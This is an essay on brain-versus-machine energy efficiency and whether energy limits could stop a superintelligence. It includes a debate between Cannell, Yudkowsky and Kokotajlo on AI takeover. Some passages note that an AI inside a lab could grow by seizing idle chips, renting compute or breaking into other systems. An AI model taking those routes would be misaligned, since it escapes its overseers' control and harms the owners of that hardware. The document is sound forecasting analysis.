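| Working value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | The brain is 7 times better |
| Carlsmith and Sharma, high end | 5 × 10¹⁵ | The brain is 660 times better |
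| Ma and Guo | 3 × 10¹⁷ | The brain is 41,000 times better |

Every row uses the same chip, yet a writer could cite a row near the top to argue that machines have caught up with biology, or the last row to argue that they are hopelessly behind.

The last row is the least credible. Ma and Guo base it on their own theory of how neurons group together, and they calculate that the brain is up to 79 percent efficient relative to the Landauer limit. The physicists Open Philanthropy interviewed expected the brain to be very far from that limit. The other rows are harder to choose between because they depend on how much a synapse and a neuron compute.

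### Energy per word

One way around the problem is to compare the energy people and machines use for the same output. Olin-Ammentorp does this for language. People typically speak about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time, or about 6 joules per word. He attributes all of this energy to the words because the brain cannot switch off its other functions, such as seeing, hearing and keeping the body running.

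Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this comparison uses a conversion of two tokens per word. In public benchmarks, 12 models running on NVIDIA chips used clearly less energy per word than a person does.

The result depends heavily on the model. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the consumption of the much larger commercial model he works with. Bahi records his figure as 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens. That is 7 joules per token, or 14 per word, more than twice the brain's figure. Couch derived this from other estimates and could not measure it. Word count is also a poor measure of thought, because a speaker may have spent an hour deciding what to say in one minute, and some models produce thousands of hidden tokens before a short answer.

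Olin-Ammentorp thinks the main differences between brains and AI hardware are in memory and learning, and that neither energy per word nor energy per operation captures them.

The models' low energy per word depends on batching, the practice of processing many users' requests together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use a single reading for every request in the batch. The energy per token is roughly:

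> energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

Requests processed in the same batch share the energy used to read the model's weights. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights fills 10 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 3 milliseconds to read that much, which at 700 watts uses 2 joules. At two reads per word, generating text for a lone user takes about 4 joules per word. If 50 users share the reads, each accounts for 0.08 joules per word, plus the energy for their own calculations, but larger batches make each user wait longer. A model that filled the chip's entire 80 gigabytes would use about 34 joules per word for a lone user, nearly six times as much as the brain uses for speech.

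The brain stays efficient while serving one person at a time because it keeps its memories where it computes. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's memory capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, assuming 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory among the 170 accelerators he considers is 288 gigabytes, the same as one Rubin chip.

This memory requirement changes the price of a brain-equivalent considerably. Holding 59 terabytes in Rubin's fast memory takes about 205 chips, which cost about $22 million, including racks. Those chips supply enough computation for about 330 brain-equivalents. If 330 copies of a system ran at once and shared the same weights, each would still cost $68,000. A single copy would need all $22 million of hardware and leave most of its computing capacity idle. Using slower memory would lower that cost, since one rack can hold up to 54 terabytes of it plus 21 terabytes of fast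 memory, but the system would run more slowly.

A person can use a new fact seconds after hearing it, and the brain changes only the regions involved. Standard language model training adjusts all of the model's weights over huge amounts of data, and the weights then stay fixed during use. If each copy of an AI system learned from its own experience as a person does, the copies' weights would come to differ, and a single read of the weights from memory could no longer serve them all. Olin-Ammentorp therefore thinks that engineers who take inspiration from biology should work on dense memory close to the processor and on learning during use, rather than on multiplication, which industry is already making more efficient.

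His argument is strongest for robots and other machines that work alone. A data centre with thousands of simultaneous requests can fill its batches easily, so the low figures per word are realistic there.

### Energy per query and per agent task

Companies and researchers have begun to estimate the energy AI uses to complete whole tasks, which avoids any assumption about the brain's operations. Bahi collected 134 such estimates from 13 sources published between 2023 and 2026. The estimates for a short chatbot answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours, mostly because people counted different things and studied different models. Five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical service of that size, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

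The lowest of the five, 0.24 watt-hours, is Google's own measurement of a median text prompt to Gemini. Google reported 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the chips actively working on the prompt. The other 0.14 comes mainly from the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling.

Bahi's typical values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short answer, 4.7 for an answer from a model that reasons at length, and 150 for a task delegated to a coding agent. An agent uses so much energy because it calls the model many times, and the model processes a growing record of the work on each call.

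The agent figure is by far the least certain. It comes from the logs of one user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who multiplied his token counts by estimates of the energy per token. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, his analysis as reposted by Skeptical Science, puts his median coding session at 600 watt-hours, with a range of 250 to 1,200. Couch estimates 41 watt-hours per session. Much of the uncertainty is about how much energy the system uses to reread text it has already processed, which no provider discloses.

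*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a research review, calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored" and suggests measuring energy per successful task, which can be much higher than energy per attempt. If an agent uses 150 watt-hours per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and succeeds half the time, it uses an average of 300 watt-hours per successful task.

### Brain, body or a share of the world's energy

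Comparing an AI task's energy use with a person's requires deciding how much of the person's energy use to count. The brain uses 20 watts and the whole body about 100. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, according to Sharma, which is roughly 2,470 watts for each of 8.1 billion people and includes food, homes, transport and everything else. The table converts each AI task into the time a person would take to use the same energy.

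| AI task | Watt-hours | Brain (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | Share of world energy (2,470 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds | Half a second |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Agent task | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 4 minutes |

Suppose a programmer would need two hours for the job that the agent does with 150 watt-hours. In that time, the programmer's brain uses 40 watt-hours, the whole body uses 200, and the programmer's share of world energy use is about 4,900. The agent uses almost four times as much energy as the brain, three quarters as much as the body, and about 3 percent of the programmer's share of world energy use.

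A fair comparison should include supporting systems on both sides or leave them out on both. The chips alone for a 16-bit brain-equivalent on Rubin draw 29 times as much power as a brain. A complete data centre, with its cooling and power supply, is more like a body, and its 2,360 watts is about 24 times the body's 100. Comparing the data centre with the brain alone gives a much higher ratio of 118.

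Under the widest boundary, the two figures are close, at 2,360 and 2,470 watts, but they don't cover the same things. The machine's figure leaves out mining, chip factories and construction, while the person's share includes all industry. The machine's figure also counts electricity, while the person's counts mostly fuel, and power stations turn only part of the energy in fuel into electricity. Even if the machine used less energy, having it do a person's job would not save the person's share, because people still eat and heat their homes when a machine takes over their work.

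The comparison also depends on whether it includes learning. A person using 100 watts consumes about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes roughly the same energy, and leading models take far more. At Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 28 gigawatt-hours, nearly 1,300 times as much as the person. Ostrovsky adds that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing at three AI companies for which Epoch has estimates.

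However, people start life with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 100-watt figure excludes the energy used by parents and schools. If we instead count a person's share of world energy use, 25 years come to about 540 megawatt-hours, and the training run used only about as much energy as 50 upbringings.

The largest difference is that a trained model can be copied, while each person has to grow up separately. Once about 1,300 copies are running, the final training run takes less energy per copy than a human upbringing at 100 watts. If the training energy is spread over a year of chatbot answers at a billion a day, about ChatGPT's rate at the end of 2024, it adds less than 0.1 watt-hours to each answer.

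## Testing whether present costs stop a system from growing

A 2026 data centre can run one brain-equivalent on about 2.4 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan, who conclude that energy requirements rule out superintelligence on present-day chips, estimate that one brain-equivalent needs more than 100 billion times as much power. Most of that gap has a simple explanation. Correcting for it leaves a narrower argument that is much harder to dismiss, based on the energy needed to match a whole population of brains.

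### From a mouse simulation to 8 billion brains

Stiefel and Coggan begin their argument with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in software, including many of the molecules in its cells.

1. Simulating 10 million mouse neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts.
2. A human brain uses 12 watts, so computer hardware is about 9 × 10⁸ times less efficient.
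3. The computer needed over eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, which is about 30,000 times too slow. Correcting for this raises the gap to 2.7 × 10¹³.
4. People achieve things in groups, so a superintelligence would have to match all 8 billion of them.
5. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. A system as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would therefore need three times as much again.

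The result, 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, is about 2 percent of the Sun's output. The calculation has an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, not 9 × 10⁸, so every later figure is four times too high. The correction for slowness is legitimate, because a computer that runs 30,000 times too slowly has to be about 30,000 times bigger to keep up.

The chimpanzee comparison is hard to reconcile with the multiplication by 8 billion. If a threefold difference in brain size separates us from chimpanzees, then modest differences in computation can matter enormously, and adding up brains is a poor way to measure what a system could do. Stiefel and Coggan use the headcount even though they say that a group's output doesn't grow in proportion to its size.

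### Simulation or ability

Most of the excess power comes from what the simulation computes. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, while the working value for matching the brain's abilities is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table breaks down the difference between their 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts per brain and the 2.4 kilowatts in a 2026 data centre.

| Source of the difference | Factor |
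|---|---|
| Arithmetical slip | 4 |
| Simulating biology instead of matching abilities | 440 million |
| Blue Brain's hardware compared with a 2026 data centre | 78 |
| All three together | 140 billion |

The middle factor is as uncertain as the working value. The hardware factor probably includes some gain from shorter number formats.

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but they think the amount of computation is fixed, just as pulling a cart takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. The work of pulling a cart can be measured the same way for an ox and a car, but nobody has a comparable measure for the computation in a piece of thinking. Simulating a neuron's chemistry doesn't provide one, because a machine might be able to think without reproducing that chemistry, as a car can pull a cart without reproducing an ox's complicated digestion.

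They also reject existing AI successes, such as writing text, as evidence that machines can match people with less computation, and would count only a system with the highest human abilities. That makes their estimate nearly impossible to test before such a system exists, but it already implies that two hours of one person's thinking would take about 650 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. If a coding agent can finish a two-hour programming job on 150 watt-hours, their estimate is too high by a factor of four trillion for that job. They could reply that programming is a limited domain, but they would then need a reason to think the remaining domains require so much more energy.

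They accept that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this "will only reduce, but not solve" the problem. That is true for 8 billion brains, but in their more optimistic case, where a system only has to beat one brain, the saving lowers the requirement from 970 terawatts to 970 gigawatts. This is less than the 1,200 gigawatts of American generating capacity they use for comparison, and correcting the slip lowers it to about 240 gigawatts. So with a saving they consider possible, a large industrial country already has enough generating capacity for one of their cases.

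Krauss's estimate of over 10 terawatts for one human mind has a similar weakness. Sandberg worked backwards from it, calculating that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the 25 or so nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation that computers then averaged. He found only one published estimate of the brain's computation near that figure, and it may treat individual protein molecules as computing elements. Graphics chips of the time used about one nanojoule per FLOP, which would have cut the power to 400 gigawatts. A 2026 data centre could run the same number of 16-bit operations per second on about 0.9 gigawatts.

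Krauss also calculated that computers would need 40 doublings in efficiency to match the brain, which would take 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg puts the doubling time at 1.57 years, which shortens the wait to 63 years. He adds that a long wait wouldn't refute people who worry about superintelligence, because most of them make no firm claim about when it will arrive. He thinks an energy estimate is much too loose to provide a reassuring limit.

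### The 100-terawatt argument

With 2.4 kilowatts per brain in Stiefel and Coggan's equation, a system three times as powerful as one brain needs 7 kilowatts, about as much as three electric kettles. A system three times as powerful as 8 billion brains needs 57 terawatts. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), or 3.3 terawatts on average. Even with the far lower power use per brain, the larger system would need 17 times as much electricity as the world uses.

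Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has run a rental market for graphics chips, bases a narrower argument on this. He expects AI to become much smarter than people eventually, but he rejects a scenario associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which a system slightly smarter than people repeatedly improves itself and overpowers humanity within a short time. Cannell reasons that such a system would need more intelligence than all of humanity, which he measures as ten billion brains. At ten graphics chips and 10 kilowatts per brain, that comes to 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts. The world's total energy use is only about 20 terawatts.

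A system can't obtain that much power by rewriting its own code. It would need new power stations or a new kind of chip, and both take years. (Cannell also thinks the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, which would leave little room for a much better chip.) The argument doesn't cover software that needs far fewer operations to do the same thinking, so he has to argue separately that such savings are small.

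His arithmetic holds over a wide range of power requirements. At 2.4 kilowatts each, ten billion brain-equivalents would still need 24 terawatts, and all the world's electricity would run only 1.4 billion of them. The arithmetic fails near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of estimates for the computing needed to match a brain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s each, ten billion brain-equivalents would need about 240 gigawatts, roughly how much world electricity use would grow between 2025 and 2027 under the IEA forecast that Infobae reports.

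Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, objects that energy is a small part of the cost. He cites Cannell's estimate, made elsewhere, that 1,000 AI agents could share 1,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each, with power and cooling costing about $2,000 per agent a year. Kokotajlo considers this negligible for a machine with general human abilities and argues that hardware 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would be good enough. Both agree that a billionfold gap in efficiency would be prohibitive, and Cannell grants that energy is not a tight limit on the first human-level systems.

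The $2,000 and 100-terawatt figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a yearly price per agent and the second is a total for all agents. Ten billion agents at $2,000 each would cost $20 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of world economic output. This assumes each agent uses 1 kilowatt. At the 10 kilowatts per agent behind the 100-terawatt figure, the cost would be ten times larger, and demand on that scale would push up the prices of chips and electricity.

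Other critics say that a builder can pay for inefficiency. Brains have to use little energy because animals must find food to supply it. Data centres buy their power, so they can waste a lot of it and still be worth running, much as an airliner burns far more energy than a bird but carries people across an ocean. Cannell replied in 2023 that builders taking this approach would soon run out of chips. A one-gigawatt site would hold about a million chips and cost over $100 billion, and he estimated that NVIDIA was making fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year.

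This obstacle did not last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined computing power of all AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the data came out in January 2026 and that the chips need over 10 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt site full of Rubin chips would run about 420,000 brain-equivalents and contain about $29 billion of hardware at Morgan Stanley's estimated rack prices.

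But it is much easier to buy many copies of a system than one enormous system. Under the scaling laws that guide AI training, a larger model also needs proportionately more data, so a model 10,000 times larger takes about 100 million times as much computation to train. If a human-level model takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the larger one takes 10³⁶. Working together at 40 percent of their peak speed, the 15 million H100s would train the human-level model in about three weeks and the larger one in about five million years.

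The power needed depends on how many brains are simulated, and the figure of ten billion is the most doubtful part of Cannell's argument. One critic called it at least 100,000 times too high and thought even ten million simulated people would probably be enough, since billions of people coordinate badly and few of them work on any given problem.

| Brain-equivalents | At 10 kW each | At 2.4 kW each |
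|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 gigawatt | 0.24 gigawatts |
| 10 million | 100 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts |
| 1 billion | 10 terawatts | 2.4 terawatts |
| 10 billion | 100 terawatts | 24 terawatts |

A single large power station could supply the power for the first row. Cannell answers that a hostile system would also have to overcome people's own computers and AI systems. Kokotajlo thinks that even if energy did stop a system's growth at around humanity's total, people would have lost control by then. Nobody knows how much thinking it takes to overpower a civilisation. Cannell has a good case that ten billion brain-equivalents cannot appear suddenly on present chips, but he has not shown that a dangerous system needs that many.

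### What the world could run now

All data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, or 55 gigawatts on average. If they ran only brain-equivalents at 10 kilowatts each, they could run 5.5 million. Eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts, so the data centres would use a third as much power as all human brains while doing less than a thousandth of the computation.

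Much of that electricity goes to ordinary computing, though. AI data centres alone drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the AI chips used 11.8, according to a Stanford report covered in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026). The IEA tracks 93 large sites built for AI. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and will reach about 50 when the sites are complete. That would raise the average site's capacity from about 180 megawatts to 540.

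In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. According to Asianet Newsable, by November it had raised this to 1,000 terawatt-hours, which is an average of 114 gigawatts.

| | Power | Brain-equivalents at 10 kW | At 2.4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 average | 55 GW | 5.5 million | 23 million |
| AI data centres, late 2025 | 29.6 GW | 3 million | 13 million |
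| 93 AI sites, September 2026 | 17 GW | 1.7 million | 7 million |
| The same sites when complete | 50 GW | 5 million | 21 million |
| All data centres, 2030 average | 114 GW | 11 million | 48 million |
| World electricity, 2025 average | 3,300 GW | 330 million | 1.4 billion |

The 2.4-kilowatt column assumes that every site has Rubin chips, which few had in 2025. Counting the chips avoids this assumption. 15 million H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed provide about 6 million brain-equivalents. Dividing 29.6 gigawatts by that number gives about 5 kilowatts per brain-equivalent, which is between the two power figures in the table. This is about one brain-equivalent for every 1,300 people.

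The same electricity can complete far more simple tasks than demanding ones. Kauf (2026) calculates in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that data centres now use enough electricity to generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Whether the present stock looks small or enormous therefore depends greatly on what people want it to do.

### Limits on speed and limits on size

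The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling every year, which the shortages of 2026 make unlikely, 6 million brain-equivalents would become 8 billion in about six and a half years.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on, is in short supply, and the IEA expects this to last until at least the end of 2027. Factories also can't meet demand for advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit. Buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the agency's findings. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large electricity users are waiting for grid connections, Infobae reports. In 2025, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent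 of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

Some developers try to bypass the grid by generating their own power. *The IEA Weighs in* counts 70 gigawatts of proposed generation at data centres, of which 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. According to the IEA, developers who rely on gas have to build 30 to 70 percent extra capacity because AI loads swing sharply and have to stay on. They also have to wait for scarce turbines.

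These bottlenecks limit the speed of growth by restricting how much equipment the world can add in a year, and manufacturers can relax them by building more factories. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA thinks the bottlenecks make the fastest near-term growth less likely, but that demand could be higher after 2030 if investment removes them. A limit on a system's final size would have to come from something that investment can't expand.

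Cannell argues against a sudden takeoff, so he needs to show only that the speed of growth is limited, and the shortages support him. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 in the last ten, according to Infobae. If all the new capacity ran constantly at full output and powered only AI, it would supply 1.2 billion brain-equivalents at 10 kilowatts each. Cannell's 100 terawatts would take more than eight such expansions, and in practice many more, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night.

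Stiefel and Coggan claim that present technology cannot support a superintelligence at all, but five-year waits for turbines are not enough to show that.

Limits on new construction also don't prevent a system from taking over existing equipment. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a system inside one of them could in principle grow several times over without any new chips. It would still have to rent the rest or break into it. Cannell, who knows the rental market well, considers even a tenfold gain by either route largely unrealistic.

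How long construction speed limits growth depends on whether that speed increases. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports the IEA's November 2026 forecast that the world's data centre capacity, now about 120 gigawatts, will grow by another 120 gigawatts by 2030. Running eight billion brain-equivalents at 2.4 kilowatts each would take 19 terawatts. At a steady 30 gigawatts a year, builders would need more than 600 years to reach that. If capacity instead kept doubling every four years, they would need about 29 years, although data centres would then use nearly six times as much electricity as the whole world does today. Chips that did ten times as many operations per joule would cut the power needed to 1.9 terawatts and the time, at the same doubling rate, to about 16 years.

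## Finding the limits of more efficient hardware

How many times engineers can repeat a tenfold gain in operations per joule depends on how far present hardware is from its limits, which differ by type of hardware. The table ranks these limits in 8-bit operations per joule and gives the power that one brain-equivalent would draw at each. It leaves out racks, cooling and idle time.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power for one brain-equivalent |
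|---|---|---|
| Rubin chip at peak speed | 7.6 × 10¹² | 130 watts |
| Human brain, at the working value | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 watts |
| Estimated limit of today's transistor technology | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 watts |
| Landauer limit, ordinary multiplier circuit | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 milliwatts |
| Landauer limit, fewest possible erasures | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05 milliwatts |
| Reversible computing | No fixed ceiling | No fixed minimum |

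The brain's position is the least certain, since at the top of Carlsmith's range it would be more efficient than today's kind of chip can ever become. The brain is an example of working hardware, not a limit on other hardware. At the working value, the estimated limit for ordinary transistors is 24 times higher than the brain's efficiency.

### Erased bits and FLOP

The Landauer limit allows up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Converting that to operations per joule requires knowing how many bits an operation erases, which depends on the operation, the length of the numbers and the circuit's design.

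If a machine adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit sum and discards the originals, it goes from 16 bits to 8, so it has erased 8. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than the 16 input bits. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil (2023) uses that figure to set an upper bound on the energy a multiplication must use, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplications per joule.

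Real multipliers erase far more bits than an ideal one because they compute the answer in many small steps and discard each result. Carlsmith's ceiling for ordinary multiplier circuits implies roughly 700 erasures per operation. Treating one erasure as one FLOP therefore overstates the ceiling by a factor of about 10 for an ideal 8-bit machine and several hundred for an ordinary one. The gap widens for longer numbers, since doubling their length quadruples the number of transistors in the simplest multiplier design.

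### The limit of today's transistors

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), a way of building switches from pairs of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient this technology could become. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

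> energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. The analysis covers 4-bit operations, which use the least energy of those that seem useful for AI, and gives a range for each quantity.

| Quantity in an ideal CMOS chip | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
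| Energy per switch, in joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Average wire length, in nanometres | 12.5 | 190 |
| Capacitance per metre, in farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A bare 4-bit multiplier takes about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during an operation, which gives the low estimate of 30 switches. The high estimate includes control circuits and assumes that idle transistors save little. The energy per switch starts at about ten times the Landauer limit, because heat would randomly flip a switch that operated at the limit.

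The figures for wires are more speculative. Capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and the low value would require a tenfold improvement that nobody has a clear way to achieve. Voltage matters more because the energy depends on its square. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but their on and off states would then differ so little that correcting the errors would probably use up the energy saved.

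With the middle value of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching costs 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and the wires cost 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times over and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because in most draws one of the two costs is well above its middle value and dominates the sum. (Their printed upper limit for wires alone, 1.3 × 10¹⁸, is ten times lower than their own inputs give, but the average comes from the inputs and should not be affected.)

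The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. To compare it with their 4-bit limit, they assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number's length in bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's figure. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of five at one standard deviation, which puts the remaining improvement between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

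Newer chips have used very little of this room. Rubin's specifications imply 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, which is 23 percent better than the H100 but still a factor of about 170 below the limit. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, a rate that would have brought almost a threefold gain in the four years between the two chips. Chipmakers have focused more on short formats, but most of the room remains there too. Rubin does about 1.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, a factor of 310 below the limit. At one doubling every 2.7 years, the remaining 170-fold gain in 16-bit arithmetic would take 20 years.

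If a whole data centre improved by that factor, a 16-bit brain-equivalent would need 14 watts instead of 2,360, which is less than the brain itself uses. Ten billion of them would need about 140 gigawatts, compared with the 100 terawatts in Cannell's argument against a sudden takeoff. Gains spread over 20 years don't refute that argument, but his total can't be used to estimate how much power the same population would need later on.

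Improving the whole data centre's efficiency that much may be harder than improving its arithmetic. The model includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but real chips also fetch data from memory. According to the figures Ho and colleagues collected, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, while a 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. Batching avoids much of this energy use.

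The limit also applies only to conventional designs. It excludes analog circuits, light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing. A breakthrough in any of these could raise the limit, so the 207-fold estimate is weak evidence of what a very capable designer could eventually build.

### How much room the brain leaves

In a 2021 passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023), Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation is roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, which would leave enormous room for improvement. His reason is that a neuron pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres to prepare for another spike. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that may be close to 100 percent efficient but has had over 1.5 billion years to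 evolve.

His figure is plausible if he is comparing the brain with an ideal machine. At the working value, the brain does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The Landauer limit with the fewest possible erasures allows about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is about 400,000 times as many. The close match to his figure is partly luck, since the working value could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Cannell replies that no practical computer could come near that ideal, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what is possible for its size. He gives three reasons.

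**Reliability.** A stored bit needs an energy barrier to protect it from heat. The chance that heat carries it over the barrier is roughly:

> error probability ≈ e^(−E/kT)

Here E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), a bit at room temperature goes wrong about 2 percent of the time. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt, it goes wrong about once in 6 × 10¹⁶ times. Cannell argues that a fast, reliable computer has to use about 1 electronvolt whenever it changes a bit, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

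**Analog multiplication.** A synapse multiplies a signal by its weight by letting more or fewer ions through. Small numbers of ions give noisy results, just as a poll of 20 people does. For a result that is accurate to a given number of bits, Cannell estimates:

> charge carriers needed ≈ 2^(2 × bits)

A multiplication with eight-bit precision needs about 65,000 charge carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, the multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At that energy per operation, matching the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

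**Wiring.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles one nanometre long, about the space that an electron takes up, and charges one reliable bit's worth of energy for each tile a bit passes through. That comes to roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. He puts the brain's wiring at 10⁹ metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and the average traffic at 10 bits per second:

> 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

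Together, wiring and synapses need at least 1 to 2 watts on this account, and the brain runs on 10 to 20.

Two of Cannell's inputs, synaptic precision and traffic, look high. He assumes eight bits per synapse, but measurements suggest about 4.7. By his formula, a multiplication at that precision takes some 700 carriers, which lowers the energy it needs almost a hundredfold. He answers that the most precise synapses dominate the average. His traffic figure is hard to reconcile with Lennie's estimate that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times per second, since each spike would then have to carry about 60 bits. With lower values for both inputs, the brain would be much further from Cannell's limit, even if all his physics were right.

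Yudkowsky also objected to the physics. He asked how a process that releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike, then pumps them all back, could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the best possible efficiency. Cannell answered that the synapse needs many carriers to multiply precisely, and that it also stores the weight and adjusts it during learning.

### The objections and the prize contest

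DaemonicSigil disputes all three reasons. The energy barrier that protects a bit has to be high only while the bit matters, so a machine can lower the barrier before erasing the bit and recover most of the energy. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog, and the unavoidable energy use of a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is at most 0.32 electronvolts, some 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of about 6,500. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

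A follow-up by the same writer, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, simulated a particle that could sit in any of four positions in a row. The outer two represented 0 and 1, with a high barrier between them. To erase the bit, the procedure gently moved the particle to the inner two positions, which had no barrier between them, then slowly pushed it to one side. The erasure failed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts and used 0.81 kT on average. Landauer's own model of a bit with a fixed barrier used about 20 kT in the same simulation. Jun and colleagues' bead experiment, which also lowered the barrier first, used a similar 0.71 kT.

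The energy saving requires a slow erasure, which in the simulation lasted about 1,200 times as long as the particle's typical interval between jumps. Michael Frank, a reversible computing specialist, said that erasure can in theory use less energy than Cannell's figure, generally by running more slowly. He added that the machinery that raises and lowers the barriers can use substantial energy, which most analyses leave out.

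Cannell's argument about wiring attracted the most detailed criticism. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, attributes the losses to a voltage mismatch. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both because that is much easier. The energy to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times more energy than necessary.

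To recover that energy, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor or invent a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical switches a few nanometres across. He thinks at least some are physically sound but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. Ho and colleagues, who assume ordinary transistors, go no lower than 100 millivolts, which would cut the energy by a factor of 25 compared with 500 millivolts.

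Cannell's strongest evidence is that his tile model correctly predicts the losses in real chips, about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre. Byrnes gets a similar number from the usual formula for charging a wire at 500 millivolts, so matching today's chips does not prove that better ones are impossible.

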